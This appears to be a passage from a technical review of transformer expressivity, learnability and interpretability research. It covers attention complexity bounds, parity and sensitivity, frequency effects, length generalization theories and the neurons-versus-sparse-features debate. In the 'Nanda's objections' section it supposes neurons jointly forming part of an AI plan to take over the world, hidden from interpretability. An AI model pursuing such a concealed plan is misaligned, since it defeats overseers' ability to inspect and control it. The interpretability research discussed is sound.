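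The faster algorithm for SAT removes the earlier reason to think that orthogonal vectors has no fast method. It doesn't yield such a method, though, because the argument works in only one direction. Chukhin reports that the conjecture about orthogonal vectors is still open. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, point out that the main bounds on attention can rest directly on that conjecture.

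One of those bounds comes from Alman and Song, who in 2023 found a sharp threshold for heads whose size grows as log n. They proved that if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in almost linear time. Once the entries reach about √(log n), the time must grow almost as n². This second result depends on an unproven assumption, which was originally SETH and is now the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

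Alman and Yu claimed more broadly that one attention head with an MLP before and after it can do some tasks that no model running in clearly less than quadratic time can do. The tasks were to find the most similar or the least similar pair among n documents, each represented by a list of zeros and ones showing which keywords it contains. They too assumed SETH. The result for the least similar pair also holds if we assume only that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard, because two documents with no keyword in common are an orthogonal pair. The result for the most similar pair needs a longer argument.

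The evidence for the remaining conjecture is mixed. In its favor, Chukhin proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates to solve the orthogonal vectors problem, if the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. But such circuits can't compute parity efficiently either, so this is limited evidence about computers in general. Against it, Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed in the same month that 3SUM, another problem long thought to need quadratic time, takes only about n^1.9992 time.

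A weaker hypothesis about SAT can't replace SETH here. The new algorithms take about 2 to the power v log log v / √(log v) steps, which is barely less than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results about other problems still hold under a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only running times of 2 to the power v^(1−ε). But N² and N^1.9 steps are both exponential in v, so that hypothesis rules out neither.

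For heads with few dimensions, Huang and Chen found an algorithm that beats quadratic time without relying on any conjecture. With d dimensions, its running time grows roughly as n to the power 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This growth is close to linear for two or three dimensions and n^1.5 for six or seven. For the 64 dimensions of a head in the original transformer, it is about n^1.94. On a million tokens, this would cut the time by a factor of only 2.3, even before counting overheads that depend on the dimension.

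## The view that training sets the limits, and a test of the rival theories

Training may not find suitable weights even when they are proven to exist. The standard example is parity. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer computes it at any length, but ordinary training did not reach such a solution. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and can then handle longer strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difference to how precisely a transformer's weights must be set.

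### Functions that depend on every bit

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. If the two answers are written as +1 and −1, it is

as_n(f) = average over x of ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾))²

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the string x with bit i flipped. Each flip that changes the answer adds ¼ × 2² = 1.

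With three bits, every flip changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is 3. For majority, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, and two of the three flips change it at each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. Parity's average sensitivity equals the number of bits, n, while majority's grows only as √n, so at 101 bits they are 101 and about 8. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

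High sensitivity is difficult for a transformer because averaging shrinks the effect of each bit, as in Hahn's earlier argument, and rescaling has to restore it. Rescaling divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so if the entries are nearly equal, it greatly magnifies their small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C × (average of M²) ≥ as_n(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

M is the product of the largest magnification in each layer, C depends on the size of the weights, and H is the number of heads. For parity, the right side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit, the right side stays small.

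Large magnification makes a solution fragile. Suppose the entries of a vector differ by about 0.001, and rescaling magnifies these differences 1,000 times. If a small change to the weights adds unrelated variation of 0.01, the magnification falls to about 100 times, and the differences that carried the answer are a tenth of their former size after rescaling.

Hahn and Rofin measured this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move slightly in a random direction. They proved that in a wide model with outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness is at least about as_n(f)/n for long enough strings, no matter how small the move. For parity, this bound is 1, the same as the squared error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the answers. So a model whose weights are almost right for parity will still fail on long strings. For majority, the bound shrinks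 toward zero as strings get longer.

They then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose with string length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, the first bit and the mean. In the runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. They also trained models on random functions of 10 bits, using only some of the 1,024 possible strings. The models filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones.

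The theorem applies only to very long strings and to transformers without a causal mask, so it can't explain a failure on short strings. It also describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes. But parity is hard to learn at any length for another reason, because a partial solution does no better than guessing. On random strings, a model that tracks all the bits except one is right half the time. For majority, a model that looks at just one of 101 bits is already right 54% of the time, so training can start with a partial solution and improve it.

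Written steps help with both problems. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, and training can correct each step separately. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low in this setup even at about 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds a favorable mathematical bound on learning parity this way.

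### Common tasks and likely answers

The effects of training also depend on what the text contains. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained on internet text would do better at common tasks and at producing likely sentences, even when a task has only one correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

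They explained this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In an exact task, the first factor should settle the answer, since only one output fits the input. But if the model gives even a little probability to other decodings, how common those outputs are in general also matters. Suppose the coded letters favor "dogs" over "they" by 10 to 1, but "they" is 100 times as common in that position. The model will then rate "they" as 10 times more likely than "dogs".

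GPT-4 was also much better at decoding text shifted by 13 letters than text shifted by 2. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text. The comparison is slightly unfair because moving 13 places in either direction gives the same letter, so a model can't make a mistake by shifting the wrong way. Pig Latin doesn't have this problem, and GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual version and 23% into a rare variant. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the rarer tasks were harder for models, not that models were incapable of them.

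Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). However, it used far more tokens when working with second letters, so measuring accuracy alone can miss an effect of frequency.

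These comparisons can't prove that frequency causes the errors, because McCoy and colleagues did not control the models' training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled it in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of text and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text came from a collection that mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned name gets this question wrong.

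At first, the models did choose the name they had seen more often. Many then preferred whichever name came first, or whichever came last, regardless of the question. Whether they went on to compare the areas depended on how many sentences comparing countries the researchers added to the text:

| Share of comparison sentences | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position, never the comparison |
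| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the comparison within 1,000 steps |

When Chan and colleagues chose text that mentioned all the countries about equally often, the preference for familiar names was much weaker. The correct method appeared earliest when the frequencies were also equal in the added sentences. Choosing different documents also changed the topics in the text, which could explain part of these results.

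The same order mostly held in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, while the 13-billion version began to after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion version after 400 billion. Chan and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failure to a lack of capacity. But a model about 40 times smaller than the 7-billion version learned the comparison when 0.1% of its training text was about areas. Its task was easier, because it was trained on sentences in exactly the test's format and may have memorized many of the pairs. Still, the 7-billion version clearly had enough weights to store the areas of some 200 countries, and it probably failed because its training data put too little pressure on it to use them for this.

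### Positional encoding and longer inputs

How a model represents word order also affects which solution it learns. Some models add sine and cosine values to each embedding. Models with rotary encoding instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. Other relative encodings learn an adjustment to the attention score for each distance. A model with a causal mask can do without a position encoding. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a marker at the start of the text gets a weight of 1/i at position i, and the model can work out the position from that weight.

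The choice matters most for length generalization, the ability to solve inputs longer than any seen in training. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) connected this ability to C-RASP, a language for programs that only count. They considered an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer fitting all inputs up to some length. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, this learner eventually settles on a solution that works at every length. If the program uses no information about position, the transformer needs no positional encoding.

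For a task without such a program, a transformer may need more parameters or larger weights as the input gets longer. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, point out that if training favors simple solutions, it will probably produce one that works only at the lengths seen in training. C-RASP is therefore partly a theory of learning, although it was designed to describe what transformers can express.

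Experiments broadly support the theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks with a C-RASP program and fell steadily with length on the others. However, the theory doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive account available but notes that no general method can calculate the required length. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), the guarantees also cover only models with absolute positional encodings or no positional encodings.

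### Seven theories and 19 tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested the five theories from the previous section against one another, along with two more. The first addition, sensitivity, predicts that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The second, Star-free, describes masked transformers whose heads each attend to exactly one position. These models can track the order of events but can't count in cycles, which parity requires.

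The researchers ran three kinds of experiment. In the first, they trained a separate four-layer transformer with rotary encoding for each input size from 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples. In the second, they trained models on input sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of three model sizes and nine positional encodings. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with reasoning turned off and input sizes up to 128.

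Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as easy if at least one model passed at the largest size. For a yes-or-no question, passing meant about 95% accuracy. In the length test, the same trained model also had to pass at every smaller size. The table shows how many predictions were correct. Its last row, which is not from Altabaa and colleagues, is the score for calling every task hard.

| Theory | Trained at the tested size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs than in training (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
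|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Sensitivity yields fewer predictions because it applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits. C-RASP clearly does best on transformers trained from scratch, but no theory beats the blanket guess on pretrained models. TC0 and MPC score poorly because each classifies 17 of the 19 tasks as easy and so rules out very little.

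C-RASP's score also somewhat overstates how well it explains the models' limits. Because it lacks lookup, it wrongly predicted that small transformers couldn't retrieve the item at a given position or do one-hop induction. Five of its 16 correct predictions, including those for two-hop and three-hop induction, also rest on this lack of lookup, but the models can do lookup, so they must have failed at those five tasks for another reason. When the researchers forced every head to attend evenly, as C-RASP assumes, the models became substantially worse at many tasks on longer inputs.

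### Where the models succeeded and failed

Small transformers learned majority at every size and applied it to strings eight times as long as those in training. This result contradicts the Star-free, AC0 and BAPO theories, which all assume that a head selects tokens instead of averaging over them.

The models failed at parity in a much more basic way. After training on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those same examples right. There are only 256 such strings, so models with about three million weights had ample room to memorize every answer. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is training, and think sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. But Hahn and Rofin's theorem on sensitivity concerns strings much longer than eight bits, so the absence of partial credit may be a better explanation. The failure also depends on the training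 method, because 39 of Hahn and Rofin's runs fitted parity on 25 bits.

Sensitivity failed to predict the results on some tasks that depend on very few bits, so low sensitivity evidently isn't enough to make a function easy to learn. The models learned the parity of two or three fixed positions, but at most one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above. When the input itself named the positions, the models never learned the task.

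Chaining lookups was also hard. The models learned one-hop induction, and 5 of the 27 combinations extended it to the longest inputs. The models solved two-hop induction only at size 8 and did not solve three-hop induction at any size. Every theory except C-RASP had predicted that all three would be easy.

The best evidence that training was at fault comes from a task in which the model reads a list of connections in a network and must determine whether a particular one is on it. Small transformers did not learn this task when only the final answer was labeled. The researchers then put the question before the list and labeled every connection as a match or not. With these changes, the models passed at every size except 128, where the best run came close. Since both the order and the labels changed, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

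No single positional encoding worked best on every task. Sine and cosine encodings did well at retrieving an item by its position when that position was among the first 20. Relative encodings did well on one-hop induction. On strings of one kind of bracket with unlimited nesting, only a model without any positional encoding succeeded at size 256, and only in one of five runs, after training on strings of at most 32 bracket pairs. The wider model with rotary encoding had failed at size 256 even when trained on strings of that size.

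### Why pretrained models did worse

The pretrained models passed only two of their 17 tasks: detecting whether a given symbol occurs and finding a connection in a list. They failed at majority and at retrieving an item by position, although tiny transformers had learned both. Size and general training therefore don't guarantee that a model has a skill its architecture supports.

But the two groups faced different conditions. The small models saw hundreds or thousands of examples of a single task and had a special token for each position. The pretrained models got a description and three examples, and had to work out which item was, say, number 57. The prediction for each task was the same for both groups, so it couldn't reflect these differences.

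With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved all the tasks at sizes up to 128 except brackets, binary addition and one retrieval task that combined three positions. Some of these failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The bracket task required it to list every legal next symbol after each bracket, and it ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the addition answers, depending on the format.

### Architecture or training

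A success in these experiments is stronger evidence about the architecture than a failure. Once a small transformer has learned majority, we know that its architecture allows it, at least up to the sizes tested. A failure might come from too few examples, an unsuitable encoding, or the limit of 2,048 training steps in the first experiment, rather than from the architecture. In binary addition, for instance, accuracy was still improving with more data and varied widely between runs.

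This also applies to failures that the theories predicted. All six theories of what transformers can express predict that reachability is hard, and the models did fail to learn it. But they failed even in networks of eight points, where the proofs set no limit. This failure therefore doesn't confirm the theories' explanation, even though the prediction was right.

The evidence favors training as the cause of several failures on small inputs, especially in parity and finding a connection. It doesn't show whether the limits proved for fixed-depth transformers begin to matter on much larger inputs. The effects of architecture and training can't be cleanly separated, because positional encoding is part of the architecture but strongly affects what a model learns in training.

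GPT-5's improvement with reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because both explanations predict it. If a single pass has too few sequential steps, written steps add more. If a function is too sensitive to learn all at once, written steps divide it into parts that are easier to learn.

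## Whether neurons, sparse features or curves are the right units

Circuits are made of connected parts, so researchers who look for them have to decide what the parts are. MLP neurons seem the obvious choice because anyone can read their values directly. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons. But most researchers stopped studying neurons one at a time because so many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. They turned to features learned by a second network, and later to curves. In late 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

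### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on circuits in image models. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more examples, which Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

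Superposition could explain this. If a network needs more features than it has neurons, it might represent two unrelated features with the same neuron because they rarely occur together. But a neuron can also be polysemantic when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but the first neuron responds to both. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by how feature directions overlap, regardless of how individual neurons respond. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity.

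### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If the meaningful directions don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder turns an internal vector h into a list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the vector as h′:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

h′ = W_dec f + b

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The vectors b and c are learned constants. In the standard version, training minimizes

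‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where each direction has length 1. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should be. It sees millions of internal vectors and finds a dictionary that describes them cheaply, and researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry.

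Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, many of which were much more specific, responding to Arabic script, DNA sequences or Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The Arabic feature did not correspond to any single neuron. This was the first good evidence that the method could separate concepts that individual neurons mixed together, and within a year researchers had extended it to millions of features in a commercial model.

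### Problems with the dictionaries

The penalty on total strength can produce features that don't match the model's own concepts. Suppose a model represents "European city" with a direction a, and what is specific to Paris with a perpendicular direction p, both of length 1. A text about Paris gives the vector a + p. A dictionary with separate entries for a and p describes this vector with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the single entry (a + p)/√2 needs one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and rebuilds the vector just as well. So training favors a "Paris" feature that has absorbed "European city", and the "European city" feature stays off whenever the city is Paris. Someone who used that feature to detect European cities would miss Paris, one of the most commonly mentioned.

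Features also split as the dictionary grows. In the 2023 study, a small dictionary had one Base64 feature and a larger one had three, including one mostly for digits and one mostly for letters. A big enough dictionary can have a separate entry for every common combination, so the number of features depends partly on how many the researchers allowed.

Even with the size fixed, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on chance. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and runs that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30% of their features. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular account from September 2026, describes similar disagreements between teams that studied the same model. It adds that a feature thought to mean "God" might be active on any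 vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

The usual scores don't detect these problems. In a common test, one language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. But sparse autoencoders can get good scores even on transformers with random weights, where the features can't reflect anything the model learned. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score can't show how many.

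In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard evaluations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. The features in the line-break study are more convincing because when researchers changed the count they had found in the model, it broke the line in a different place. Each feature needs a test like this before anyone relies on it in a circuit.

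### Agreement circuits with about 200 neurons

The case against neurons rested partly on an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work usually compared sparse features with the output of an MLP layer rather than with its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a matrix combines the values of the layer's 14,336 neurons into an output of 4,096 entries, so each entry mixes all of the neurons.

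The difference matters because the nonlinearity applies to each neuron's value separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore affects the computation, so training can favor lining up meanings with them. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. No such nonlinearity is applied to the 4,096 entries of the output, so their axes are largely arbitrary.

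Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" instead of "do". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences each to find a circuit and 40 to test it. Let m be the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and computed

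faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the result when every candidate unit has its average value. They also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else. This gives a measure called completeness, which has the same formula with m_rest in place of m_circuit. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone, 0.1 for the rest and 0 for neither. Then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.025. A perfect circuit would score 1 and 0.

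Switching from layer outputs to neuron values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Sparse features still did a little better until the researchers also changed how they chose neurons. The older method estimates a neuron's importance by changing its value in steps from its level on one sentence to its level on another and adding up the effects, which is slow and noisy in deep models. The newer method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for one sentence and estimates every neuron's effect in a single backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as few as with sparse features. The researchers checked the circuits on the original model and saw similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

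Using neurons also avoids a problem with learned dictionaries. A dictionary never rebuilds the model's vectors exactly, so circuits made of its features include error terms that nobody can interpret. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

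But a small circuit doesn't prove that each of its neurons has one meaning. The agreement task only requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural, and a neuron that carries this information here could do something unrelated in another text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number*, which studies the same grammatical property, takes the opposing view. It attributes polysemantic neurons to the freedom to rotate a network's internal vectors, which the nonlinearity only partly removes.

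### Taking another look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 essay, now thinks the field misread its most famous example, the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its activity. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

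Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Base64 web addresses and some Bengali text, which contained "pr" words once the addresses were decoded and the Bengali was translated. Someone who saw only the list of texts could easily think such a neuron responded to a random mixture.

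InceptionV1 provides the most direct evidence against superposition as the cause of hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts to share them, the concepts should still have shared neurons in the improved version, which had no more neurons than the original. Cammarata blames the original design, which made the later layers overflow, and poor tools for viewing neurons.

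The evidence for language models comes from Cammarata's audit of what the essay calls neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

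The word "pole" is important here. Most current models use gated neurons, whose activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are learned vectors. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly shut unless g · x is positive. When the gate is open, the second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds a multiple of its output vector w to the residual stream or subtracts one. Cammarata counts these two cases separately. This is reasonable, since they have opposite effects, but it also means that a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

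Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The 2023 project had a language model write descriptions of the neurons and scored how well those descriptions predicted activations, while the new figure depends on a judgment that related uses belong together. Because the model is the same, better tools and a looser standard must account for the whole increase, but these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

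*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, followed in November with more formal tests. The researchers trace the small circuits around each neuron and group its activations into "modes". For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. They then check whether a written description is enough to predict when the neuron will be active, or to write a new text that activates it. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

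### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can also look messy because researchers study what activates it and ignore what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at neurons' outputs instead. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

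Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns only what a neuron contributes at one moment. A neuron that helped with one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not count against it. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs' meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network. Researchers could therefore compare neurons in different layers, which would seem impossible if each layer used its own code.

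These neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

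There is also some theory for why neurons might specialize. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studied simple MLPs on inputs that fall into clusters. A substantial fraction of the neurons each aligned with a single cluster, and many of those were active mostly on inputs from that cluster. Natural text falls into far less tidy groups, so this result shows only that ordinary training can produce such neurons without any pressure toward interpretability.

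### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

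This is a serious problem, because a clever enough person can find a theme in almost any list. *NeuronScope* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the definition of one job. It uses AI agents to break a neuron's activations into simple conditions and group the similar ones. It split one neuron's activations into uses about causes and uses of prepositions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method without its refinement step found about five groups per neuron. Cammarata might call five such groups one job with offshoots, so the two results could describe much the same neurons.

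Cammarata argues that the network's own grouping is what counts. If a neuron responds to two things, they are probably similar to the network, even if people would classify them separately. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage in which Cammarata compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run. On this view, what matters is what a neuron lets through, and monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question". That may be right, but it weakens the headline figure, because a count of neurons with one recognizable theme doesn't show what those neurons do to the rest of the network.

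Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron represented a single concept. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks that, when active together, form part of a plan to take over the world. Descriptions of the two neurons would reveal nothing about the plan. Cammarata expects circuits to become easier to understand as researchers describe more neurons, because each explanation limits what the neighboring neurons can be doing. The agreement circuit shows that this can work for a simple task, but nobody has shown that it works for anything like a plan.

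Cammarata's percentages also depend on the threshold above which an activation counts, and weak activations can add up. Suppose all 14,336 neurons in a layer are active at strength 0.02, with nearly perpendicular output vectors of length 1. Their sum has a length of about 0.02 × √14,336, or 2.4, which is more than one neuron contributes at strength 1. Tigges and colleagues therefore tested which activations a model needs. To recover its reasoning, they had to restore some activations in which both the gate and the other factor are negative.

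### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream can still be in superposition, and clean neurons would make this hard to avoid. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but writes into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron had its own concept, that layer alone would add 3.5 concepts per dimension. The bound on overlaps given earlier implies that at least two of the output vectors would have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.013 or more. The layer could avoid this only if its neurons shared output concepts so often that fewer than about 4,000 directions were left.

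A neuron can respond to a single feature even though it reads from a stream where features overlap. Its gate can stay closed when there is a little interference and open only when the right feature is clearly present. Cammarata's evidence is therefore about whether a layer's neurons each represent unrelated concepts because the layer has too few neurons. It doesn't contradict the theory that overlapping directions in the stream cause errors, and that wider models do better because they have less overlap.

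Neurons can't be the only unit either, because attention heads do much of the computation. In the line-break circuit, heads in the first two layers write the character count as a curve, and a complete catalog of MLP neurons would not show how. Arora and colleagues also left the attention heads running when they tested their circuits. Some of Cammarata's colleagues prefer curves for other purposes. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* argues that precise control of models will come from the geometry of representations. A curve is a good unit when a quantity varies smoothly and researchers know what to vary, but it does not help explain a neuron for "John".

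### How to settle the dispute

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different things about how neurons come to have several meanings. Both predict that larger models will have more specific neurons, so making models wider can't decide between them. These tests could:

| Test | If neurons pack in unrelated concepts | If neurons grow related offshoots |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same model from several random starts | The concepts that share a neuron differ from run to run | Similar groups appear again and again |
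| Follow a neuron through training | A new meaning need not resemble the old one | The main meaning comes first and related ones branch off |
| Ask raters who don't know which is which to find a theme in real neurons and in mixtures of two neurons' texts | They do about equally well on both | They do much better on the real neurons |

The last test would also address Nanda's complaint about loose definitions. If raters assigned a single job to 90% of the artificial mixtures, the figure for Qwen3-32B would mean very little.

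To choose between neurons and sparse features, researchers could describe every unit in a layer, predict its activations on new text from the description alone, and run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations. The increase in loss would measure what the descriptions leave out, including weak activations and rare meanings. The same test on random directions would provide the baseline that many sparse autoencoder studies lacked. Adam Scherlis's test of idealized induction patterns was a small version of this experiment for attention heads.

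## Why arithmetic and letter counting go wrong

A calculator adds correctly because it follows an exact procedure. A language model might have learned such a procedure, an approximation that is usually close enough, or a collection of shortcuts that each cover some cases. An exact procedure makes no mistakes within its range, an approximation makes small errors, and shortcuts fail when they don't favor the right answer strongly enough. Researchers have found evidence of all three in transformers.

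### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest example of an exact procedure comes from a network that learned only addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

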